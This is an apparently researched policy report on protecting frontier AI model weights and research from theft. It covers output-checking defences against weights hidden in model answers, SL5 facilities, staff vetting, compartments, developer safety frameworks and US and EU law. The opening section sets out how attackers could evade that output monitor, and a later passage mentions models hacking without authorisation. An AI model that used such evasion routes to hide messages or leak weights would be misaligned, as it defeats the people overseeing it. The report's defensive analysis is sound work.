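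The baseline for that factor is an attacker who can send any tokens, including gibberish. Even a simple filter for strange text would already slow that attacker down, so the method would add less at a lab that had one. The paper also assumes that weights can't be compressed. If a thief could shrink them tenfold, the upper end of what Tan and colleagues found, 200 days would become 20. But the 0.5% is an upper limit, and a real attacker would probably get less through.

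The paper is also inconsistent about false alarms. Its abstract gives a rate below 1% of tokens, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. If answers are 500 tokens long, a 1% rate would produce about five false alarms per answer, and a 0.01% rate about one in every 20 answers. A security team could manage the lower rate, but the higher one could overwhelm the team unless it acted only on patterns across many answers.

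The method might do worse on a commercial service. When the team sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, about 95% of the points in the answers had only one continuation, compared with 99.8% when they ran a Llama model on their own system. More variation between honest runs gives an attacker more places to hide data. The team also didn't test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a smaller model drafts tokens to speed up a larger one. An attacker might also find prompts that produce unusually many plausible continuations.

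The guarantee holds only if the attacker does not control the checking server, the records or the random numbers, and cannot predict which answers the server will check. It also assumes that no data leaks in other ways, such as through the timing of replies. These assumptions are demanding against a state because it could try to compromise the server and its checker together. Rinberg and colleagues suggest separate teams and isolated hardware for the checking, and present the method as one defence among several. They expect it mainly to help labs move from SL3 to SL4. The method detects hidden messages but does not block them, so the lab still has to act on the alarms.

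A lab could also shrink its answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that text compresses much better than weights, so a lab that compresses its answers can set a stricter limit on outgoing data without cutting off customers. It suggests keeping the most capable model behind a gateway, where it answers only very short questions from a weaker model that writes the full reply. If each reply took 10 bits from the stronger model and the service handled 100 million requests a day, 125 megabytes would leave the protected area daily. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 22 years to leave. Customers would, however, be paying for text from the weaker model.

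### Why preparation takes until 2028 or 2029

The Task Force wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not expect them to work at SL5 straight away. In six months, a lab can change access rules or install new monitoring. It could hardly build a shielded data centre in that time, and it cannot add a security feature to a finished chip.

Decisions about chips probably have to come first. Manufacturers have to include security features in a design before they send it to the factory, and Thiergart and colleagues expect the features to take years to develop. If the whole process took three years, a lab that wanted the chips in 2029 would have to agree on the requirements in 2026. The lab would then depend on the manufacturer to keep to the plan, which might mean reducing the performance that most other customers want.

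Nevo suggests starting with small government-backed sites that run models but do not train them. These would be easier to build than a full training centre and would show which protections work in practice. They could also house a model found after training to need stronger protection than its developer could provide. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

The Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that hosts the SL5 Task Force, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the current path labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. Both dates fall before or around the time the Task Force hopes labs will be ready.

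Six months is also a long time to wait once a lab has a model worth stealing. The weights would sit behind weaker defences during the switch, and moving them to an enclave afterwards would not undo a theft. A lab would do better to decide whether to switch before it trains such a model, even though it can only guess at that point what the model will be able to do.

### Connecting several sites

The Task Force is unsure whether a lab can protect long-distance connections from a state. Its design puts two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link, one after the other, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the data. But both devices might use the same mathematical method, and a weakness in that method could defeat both. The NSA's December 2026 warning about undisclosed cryptographic discoveries makes this concern more pressing, although it is not public which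 methods those discoveries affect.

The rules for enclaves create a different problem for labs that train one model across several data centres. During training, the sites regularly exchange updates that can be as large as the model. Thiergart and colleagues do not allow direct network connections between enclaves, so staff would have to carry any transfer above the egress limit on encrypted drives. If a training run needed 100,000 updates and the sites could exchange only one a day, the run would take more than 270 years.

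Researchers would need methods that let each site work independently for much longer. The paper mentions daily exchanges during reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, but calls the idea speculative. It acknowledges that training across sites may be infeasible under these rules. A lab would then have to fit its largest training runs into one facility or accept weaker protection for the links.

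### Where labs would need the government

Some of the missing protections exist, but only the government and its contractors can get them. The NSA certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the one in the draft, and the Trusted Foundry programme provides chips from vetted manufacturers. Nevo adds that the government has kept some anti-tampering technology to itself because it is sensitive, and argues that agencies should license or release more of it. Sharing it widely would help labs, but would also give foreign services more chances to study it.

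Thiergart and colleagues also question whether a company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They suggest labs might need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

Labs would also need the government's help to test their defences against a state-level attack. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command attack strategically important AI systems every three months, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. Labs would then have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. These attacks would be much more realistic than any a commercial security firm could carry out. But if an agency used one of its secret flaws and the lab fixed it, the agency could lose that flaw for spying, so the agencies might hold back their best methods.

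## Vetting, monitoring and limiting what staff can see

Isolated networks and shielded rooms do little to stop an employee who has permission to be inside, so labs also need controls on people. These start before someone joins and continue after they leave. Each control works against some kinds of insider and hardly at all against others.

### Checks before hiring

An ordinary background check covers a candidate's identity, criminal record, education and past jobs. It works best against applicants with false identities, although a North Korean whom KnowBe4 hired as an engineer passed one. A lab can make it harder to use a false identity by meeting new staff and handing them their laptops in person. Background checks miss most insiders who decide on their own to steal, since they have usually done nothing wrong when they apply. They also miss anyone a foreign intelligence service approaches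 after hiring.

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room, had an excellent record. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) report in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that he had studied at MIT, worked at Meta, obtained a green card and lived in the United States for more than a decade before OpenAI hired him. He was also a part-time partner at a venture fund that invests in Middle Eastern technology. An interviewer might have asked about that role, but it was hardly a reason to reject him.

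Thiergart and colleagues want labs to vet people according to what they can access. Their draft standard for SL5 gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. All staff would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances.

| Tier | Checks | Monitoring | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary company access) and SenL-2 | Questionnaire and baseline checks | Periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
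| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Closer | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Closer still | Notice of travel, acceptance of two-person rules |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | The same interviews | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The lab would repeat the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. That difference is small given how much more damage a custodian could do. Someone recruited just after a check could work for a foreign service for a year before the next one.

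Only staff at SenL-5, the top tier, may enter the shielded areas without an escort, but those areas contain every terminal on the isolated network. Ordinary researchers would therefore need either SenL-5 status, which is meant for custodians of the weights, or a SenL-5 colleague to escort them whenever they used the network.

### What a government clearance can find out

Government investigators can compare a candidate's answers with intelligence and police records that a private company can't see. Lying on the SF-86 security clearance form is a federal crime, while an applicant who lies to a private employer usually risks losing only the job. Some agencies also use polygraphs, which the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using.

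State law restricts private checks further. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that a California employer that commissions a background report from an outside firm must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and get written permission. The candidate can also ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

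A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers a partial solution by directing US agencies to help willing AI companies with security, including personnel vetting. The government could keep the sensitive information to itself and give the lab only a recommendation. But a candidate rejected on that basis might never learn why, or be able to correct a mistake.

Security clearances also fail to stop some spies. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the US Defense Department, covers Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. Of those who began after 1990, about 63% had a clearance for classified information, and two-thirds had volunteered to spy. Most of these known spies had therefore passed a stricter process than any private lab can run. The figures don't measure how often clearances fail, because millions of people hold one and they are the people with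 access to secrets.

Screening also works poorly when offenders are very rare. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. Even on generous assumptions about accuracy, a polygraph programme that caught eight of the ten would flag about 1,600 loyal employees. A lab using a similarly imprecise test would have to investigate hundreds of innocent people for every spy it found.

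### Access by role and compartments

A lab can limit each staff member's permissions to what their job requires. At ISL3, RAND's third level of protection for research, staff receive the most powerful permissions only for a particular task, and those permissions expire when the task ends. These limits stop impostors and self-starters from browsing unrelated projects, but not from taking what they need for their own work.

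Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate compartmentalisation with an imaginary lab that has found a training recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in compute. Dr Chen, who works on the team that selects training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL2, her manager asks the head of the other team, who sends a summary of the part she needs. This takes almost no extra resources, but it relies on managers' judgment.

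At ISL3 the two teams have codenames, ALPINE and SUMMIT, and separate confidentiality agreements. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it to SUMMIT through a logged channel. Because ALPINE has never sent SUMMIT anything before, the system alerts the security team. An insider who requested material from many compartments would set off a series of these alerts.

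At ISL4, two people from ALPINE have to approve the request. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controlled every SUMMIT server still could not read ALPINE's files. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her, and her computer restricts where she can send anything she writes based on that copy.

At ISL5, Chen does not know who works on ALPINE. An administrator passes on her question, two researchers prepare the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it between buildings on a storage drive under a two-person rule.

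Compartments are one of the few defences that still work after vetting has failed. A planted agent or a recruit on Chen's team would see only a few sentences about data, and a foreign service would have to recruit someone else to get the recipe. Hidden marks are less useful against spies because the lab can use them to identify a leaker only if it finds the leaked copy, and an intelligence service can keep that copy hidden.

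Someone inside ALPINE can still memorise the recipe or talk about it carelessly. Senior managers also see information from different compartments, because they need an overview of the work to decide what to fund. That makes an executive conference room, like the one at OpenAI, an attractive place to hide a microphone.

### Two-person control

Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to approve sensitive operations on the most capable models and the keys that protect them. The lab could split a cryptographic key between two people so that neither half works alone. At least one SenL-5 custodian would have to take part in any operation on the weights. Two authorised people would always have to be present in the shielded areas.

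Requiring a second person's approval is a strong defence against a self-starter or an impostor acting alone. It may also protect staff from coercion, because threatening an engineer who can't act alone is less useful. It does not help against two people working together or a colleague who approves requests without reading them. Nor does it prevent careless talk or protect documents that staff may read without approval.

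The draft includes NIST's advice to consider rotating these duties, which makes collusion harder. Suppose two of a lab's 20 custodians are conspiring, and the lab picks partners at random. Each time one of them carries out an operation, there is a 1 in 19 chance that the other is the partner. Over 20 such operations, the chance that they are paired at least once is about 66%. Rotation therefore mainly delays the conspirators, giving the lab more time to catch them in other ways.

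### Monitoring, travel and contacts

At ISL3, software learns how each person normally works and flags unusual behaviour. At ISL4, a security team also combines records of building entries, travel and unusual meetings with the content of messages. Staff in powerful roles must take holidays so that a colleague takes over their work and may notice something wrong.

Monitoring works best against self-starters and impostors who collect more than their jobs require. Comparing badge records with network logins might have exposed Linwei Ding, because a colleague scanned Ding's badge at Google while Ding was in China. Monitoring is much less likely to catch a patient insider who takes only material they handle in their normal work, and it can't detect secrets shared in conversation outside the office.

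False alarms are the main practical difficulty. If the software wrongly flags each of a lab's 5,000 employees once every 1,000 working days, the security team gets five false alarms a day. Privacy law is another obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much of this monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict rules on personal and biometric data.

Travel and contact rules are meant to detect recruitment early, when it may still look like a conference invitation or a well-paid consultancy. Staff report foreign contacts from SenL-3 upwards and also give notice of travel from SenL-4 upwards. RAND's ISL4 adds prior approval for trips to high-risk countries and requires staff with access to the most sensitive research to disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure.

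These rules depend on employees reporting honestly, and one who has already agreed to spy won't. Alfozan, however, had been quite open about his contacts. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) relays a New York Times report that in September he told an Arabic podcast about a group of Saudi technology workers who advised organisations in the kingdom. Under the SenL-3 rules, the security team would probably have learned about both these contacts and his venture fund job. Neither is evidence of spying, but together they would have justified talking to him and checking whether his access matched his job.

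### Departure

When someone leaves, a lab should cut off their accounts, collect their devices and remind them what they may not disclose. It can also review their past activity, since people who take files to a new employer often do so shortly before leaving, as Ding did. At ISL4, guards may search bags whenever staff leave a secure area.

Exit checks work mainly against employees who decide on their own to steal. A recruit or an impostor is more useful to a foreign service while still employed, and so has good reason to stay. The SL5 draft also restricts what custodians can do after they leave, but the courts would have to enforce those restrictions, and they may not be able to reach a former employee who has moved abroad.

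### What labs were doing by November 2026

Labs had tightened their vetting before the Alfozan case. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* cites a June 2024 Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that companies including Google and OpenAI were screening staff and applicants more closely. Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

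Constantin relays a more detailed account from November 2026, in which the Financial Times cited unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. It describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" that close off parts of OpenAI's offices, and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has its own building in Menlo Park, which other staff can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

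OpenAI has also brought in people with intelligence experience. It has reportedly hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA.

Anthropic has reportedly hired people from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council, whose members include former senator Roy Blunt and former CIA deputy director David Cohen. The company told a newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In its share-offering documents, it warned that competitors and state-backed actors might pressure staff after they are hired.

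These measures resemble parts of RAND's ISL3 and ISL4, but they are weak evidence of how well the labs protect their research. A closed building keeps out colleagues from other departments, but it doesn't stop someone on the team inside who has been recruited by a foreign intelligence service. An advisory council can help a lab reach officials in Washington, but it does not review access logs. The number of people at each lab who can read its most important research would be more useful, but none of the three companies has published it.

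### The dispute over foreign-born staff

Alfozan's arrest revived an argument about whether American labs should employ foreign nationals in sensitive jobs. A Washington Post article quoted by Slashdot reported that Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril and the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire called on the industry to focus on hiring US citizens. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft". In March, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had told a court that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the department's concerns about the company.

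Their best argument is that governments can coerce employees. A government can threaten relatives who live in its territory, and Chinese law requires citizens to support state intelligence work. An honest employee can therefore become an unwilling spy with nothing in their past for a background check to find.

The other side points out that American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. According to Just Security, a Georgetown University research centre found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. The share who are foreign nationals is lower, since many of these people have become citizens. Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, said in April that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American, and called for a faster route to citizenship for foreign staff.

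Exclusion could also lead to the leaks it is meant to prevent. A researcher dismissed from an American lab still remembers its methods, and China is recruiting such people. A Chinese company could gain that knowledge with a job offer, whereas before the dismissal a foreign intelligence service would have had to persuade the researcher to betray an employer.

Anti-discrimination law also makes it hard for labs to exclude foreign staff. American employers generally may not reject people because of their national origin, and many green-card holders are also protected from rejection because of their citizenship. There are exceptions where a law, a government contract or a clearance requirement demands it. A lab that excluded foreign staff on its own initiative would risk lawsuits, so a general ban would probably have to come from the government.

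The US government came close to barring foreign employees from frontier models in June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, and the company had to cut off its own foreign staff and customers everywhere. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Just Security, The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected.

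Nationality is a poor predictor of espionage even if foreign nationals are more likely to spy. Suppose a lab employs 3,000 Americans and 2,000 foreign nationals, and that one of the Americans and four of the foreign nationals spy for foreign states. A foreign national would be six times as likely as an American to be a spy, but excluding all 2,000 would remove 1,996 innocent people and leave one spy in place. The result would be similar for any realistic number of spies.

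Herbig's study partly supports both sides. Americans who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised citizens and to have foreign ties, so such ties matter. But everyone in the study was a US citizen, so a citizens-only rule would have stopped none of them. KnowBe4's impostor was also American on paper. Alfozan's green card made him a US person under export-control law, so an order like the one in June would not have applied to him either.

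Just Security argues for technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. Defence contractors and chipmakers have used such plans for decades. Most staff would need only basic checks, while the few who could copy raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest. For people in between, the lab would look at regular travel to certain countries, contact with those countries' officials and business ties there. It would also log staff prompts to its internal models and the outputs, because a model can generate controlled information that is not in any file.

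Nationality would still affect some decisions under this approach. Chinese nationals may need an individual licence for some work, and US policy is to refuse them licences for weapons-related data, so a lab might have to keep them out of certain tests of whether its models can help build weapons. At ISL5, RAND would also limit the most sensitive research to people within one country's clearance system.

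For most jobs, however, controls based on role and conduct are better than controls based on nationality. They also apply to Americans, and they can address coercion more precisely. Vetters can check whether an employee has close relatives within a hostile government's reach, which is true of some US citizens but not all foreign nationals.

### What monitoring costs a lab

The experts RAND consulted about protecting research generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would slow the work. They disagreed about whether a lab's secrets were valuable enough to justify the delay.

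Labs can easily underestimate how much compartments hinder research. Suppose 200 researchers each ask another compartment one question a week, and that approving, writing and checking each answer takes three hours. That adds up to 600 hours a week, the full-time work of 15 people. Researchers will also never ask some questions, because they can't see how a project might help them if they don't know it exists. A lab that depends on combining ideas could lose more from compartments than from an occasional theft.

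Monitoring can also damage trust, especially if it seems to target particular nationalities. According to the Washington Post, two unnamed OpenAI employees described tense conversations after the arrest about what it would mean for immigrant workers. Staff who feel under suspicion are less likely to report a strange approach from a recruiter or admit that they said too much at a conference, so the lab loses information that its software can't replace.

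The risk to internal dissent is more serious. A system that reads messages and tracks meetings to find spies can just as easily identify someone who has contacted a regulator or complained about safety. Staff have reason to worry, since OpenAI has dismissed people who had raised concerns, citing their handling of information. RAND includes whistleblower protection among its ISL2 measures and adds message monitoring only at ISL4.

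Labs can reduce the danger of monitoring being used against staff who make safety complaints by keeping complaint channels outside the monitoring system and banning searches for people who use them. They should also apply two-person control to the security team, because its members can read almost everyone's messages and are therefore as attractive to a foreign intelligence service as the staff who look after the model weights.

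## What developers have promised, what the law requires, and what security costs

Labs mostly decide for themselves how many of these controls to adopt. Since 2023 the leading developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which describe the model capabilities that would lead them to tighten safeguards and security. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but most risk management in the industry is still voluntary.

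### What five developers promise

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document on how its practices fit new laws, but kept the framework as the foundation. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI set the terms below in 2025 and may have revised them since.

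| Developer and edition | Capability that triggers stronger security | Attackers it aims to stop | Attackers it leaves out | Who checks | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic training in making known chemical or biological weapons | Under its 2025 standard: criminals, corporate spies, less sophisticated insiders, state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods | Under the same standard: states that target the company, sophisticated insiders | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; outside reviewers in some cases | A narrower definition of automated research; fewer staff see unredacted risk reports |
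| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | No class named | None named | An internal advisory group, management and outside security auditors | A companion document on legal compliance (May 2026) |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Several thresholds; the highest is full automation of an AI research team | RAND's SL2 for most thresholds, SL3 for much faster AI research, SL4 for automated research | States, except at SL4; even there, their top-priority operations | Internal councils | A threshold for harmful manipulation; reviews of some internal uses |
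| Meta, February 2025 | Ability to help substantially with a catastrophic attack, or to make one possible | Hackers and thieves in general | None named | Senior management | First edition |
| xAI, August 2025 | None; the promise covers all critical model information | Motivated attackers other than states | States, by implication | Staff responsible for particular risks | Replaced a February draft |

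Google DeepMind is the only one of the five to give each threshold a RAND security level. But it calls these levels recommendations for the whole industry, and may adopt them only if others do. Meta limits its promise for the most dangerous models to security that is technically feasible and commercially practicable. A lab could meet that condition with almost any level of protection, since the lab itself decides what it can afford.

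OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, in the newsletter ailabwatch, High ability in AI self-improvement triggers only security controls, whereas the other two areas also trigger safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had not specified its response to Critical abilities, but promised to halt development of any model with them until it had. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI announced additional security controls. It promised the same approach for models such as Astra in a later post on critical cyber capabilities. A lab that chooses its controls as it nears a threshold can match them to the model it has, but that is too late for the chips and buildings that SL5 requires.

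### Anthropic and state attackers

The ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covered threats from criminal gangs, hacktivists, corporate spies and state hackers who try common methods on many targets. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with a novel chain of attacks, and roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

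Version 2.2 also excluded more insiders from the threats the standard covers. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, but from 14 May 2025 the standard excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk behind ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said that a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) is more likely to cause this than theft is, and that few employees could steal the weights. This argument is reasonable when the threat is amateurs who want help with a weapon, but it doesn't apply to a foreign intelligence service that wants the model for itself and needs only one employee to get it.

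Version 3.4 no longer contains a list of excluded attackers. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but doesn't name anyone they must stop. **The exclusion of state programmes has gone from the text, but Anthropic has not promised to stop them.**

The protections are still substantial. Anthropic's (2026) web page for the policy includes a non-binding plan from October 2024, with measures ranging from sweeps for listening devices to fake model weights that expose intruders. Staff would get only temporary access to the real weights, and would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval.

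Anthropic now includes defence against states in its recommendations for the whole industry. It thinks developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once a model could replace a world-leading weapons scientist or automate AI research. It says it cannot commit to that level on its own. For models that automate research, Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security projects, which it had launched by April 2026, and to keep logs of all critical development work. AI would search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff.

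Even the recommendation may fall short of Anthropic's aim, which is a strong argument that stealing the weights would not help even teams backed by top-tier states cause a catastrophe. SL4 does not cover a state's highest-priority operations, and a model that automates research could well be the target of one. Anthropic also suggests that developers and states bound by a credible safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. But intelligence services have often spied on countries with which their governments had agreements, so a lab would be unwise to relax its security on that basis.

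These recommendations replaced firmer promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of competitors from what it thought everyone should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

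Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is about to build a model that can automate AI research and that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the promise applies.

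### Who checks the promises

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must get an outside review only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they see everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing. A separate review, about once a year, covers only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

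The July 2026 revision narrowed the definition of automated research. Anthropic now considers the threshold crossed if AI could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if the overall pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI's contribution. If AI contributes a great deal but other factors slow progress, the second condition is not met, and the compulsory review might never begin. Anthropic says it made the change to detect runaway acceleration, but a model that doubles a lab's research output is worth stealing whether or not the field as a whole speeds up.

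Developers still publish little detail about security. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has less than a page on the security of model weights.

All five developers, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a two-page White House accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to internal controls, an internal team to test them, an independent auditor and oversight by a board committee. The controls cover what models can do, including whether they hack other systems. Mascellino mentions no commitment to protect the models from theft, though an auditor with access to a lab's systems could easily check that protection too. The accord is voluntary, and President Trump called it morally binding.

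### How the frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The team published a score, supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement for each company on each criterion.

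Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 companies would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall isn't due to a lack of known methods.

The study counts security against theft as containment, which is part of risk treatment. The median score for risk treatment was 21%, and combining the best practices would have given 54%. These scores also cover safeguards against misuse and evidence that models are safe. Some governance findings also bear on security. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in any detail, for which it scored 75%.

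A low score means that a company has promised little. Its defences may still be strong, because a lab with excellent security would score badly if it kept the details secret. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, that they graded whether a commitment exists more than how good it is, and that scoring involves judgment. The standard also comes from earlier work by some of the same people, and a different group might have chosen other criteria. Anthropic's score is for the version of its commitments that it replaced in February 2026.

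The study is more useful as evidence of how few commitments outsiders can hold companies to. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" where a company would have to do something burdensome. Several companies also measure their risk against that of their competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let the whole industry lower its standards, with each company citing the others as justification.

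### What the law requires

California and New York require labs to publish a security policy, while the European Union also requires adequate security. None of the three requires a lab to reach a particular RAND security level.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework, which must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. They may redact details to protect their security or trade secrets.

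Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including violations of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a lab that promised SL4 and fell short could be fined, while one that promised "appropriate measures" would be very hard to prosecute. The fine is also small compared with the cost of the roughly 100 security staff that SL4 calls for, which would be $30 million a year at $300,000 each.

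The legal duties apply to the compliance documents, which are often separate from the better-known frameworks. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what current law requires, and Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents. A company could therefore probably remove a promise from its voluntary policy without breaking California law, if its compliance document never contained that promise.

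New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have required large developers to have reasonable protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, which it did in 2026. Like California's law, the amended act requires developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of their weights. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

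The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice. A company that signs the code must set and meet a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The code lists measures such as encryption, background checks, outside security reviews and a register of every device that holds the model's weights. A company may replace any of these with a measure that works as well.

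An earlier draft of the code set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final text dropped this minimum. A company must still consider what its models can do when it chooses its security goal, so regulators could object to a weak one. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still meet the AI Act's security requirement another way.

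All three regimes protect models but mostly don't cover research. A lab that lost its best training recipe through an engineer's carelessness might not have violated any of them. Trade secret law gives companies a mild incentive to protect research, since a company that takes no reasonable measures to keep a method secret can lose the right to sue whoever takes it. The laws also require companies to report some incidents to the authorities.

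### Arguments that depend on the size of the lead

Labs and governments have to judge whether protection against theft by states is worth its cost, because no law settles the question. The answer depends largely on how far a lab's models are ahead of its competitors' models and of the best model anyone can download.

Strong security slows research, and the delay may be too much for a lab with a small lead. Suppose security slows a lab's work by 5%, or about two and a half weeks a year, and that a theft would wipe out its lead. If the lead is a year, the security makes up for the delay if it cuts the annual chance of theft by five percentage points. If the lead is three months, it has to cut that chance by 20 points, and if the lead is one month, by 60. This calculation counts only the lab's competitive position, but it shows why a lab in a close race may reasonably refuse measures that a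 clear leader should accept.

Labs sometimes accept delays for safety. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in December that the company would wait at least six weeks before training its newest model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described it as a delay to the model's release, and quoted chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company was concerned that models might hack without authorisation, not that someone might steal them. Still, it voluntarily accepted a longer delay than a 5% slowdown would cause over two years.

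A lab that pays for strong security has to compete with others that don't, and a thief who cannot get into one lab can try another with a similar model. If five labs each had an independent 10% chance of losing an equally good model this year, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did. If one lab became impossible to steal from, that chance would fall only to 34%, or by less if thieves turned to the other four. If all five halved their risk, it would fall to 23%. This is a good argument for a common minimum standard rather than relying on one company's conscience. The argument fails when one lab is far ahead, because a thief can't get a similar model elsewhere.

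Distillation and open models also reduce what a lab gains from guarding its weights. Stealing a model would be pointless if an equally good one were free to download. The EU's code of practice already reflects this by exempting a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is free to download.

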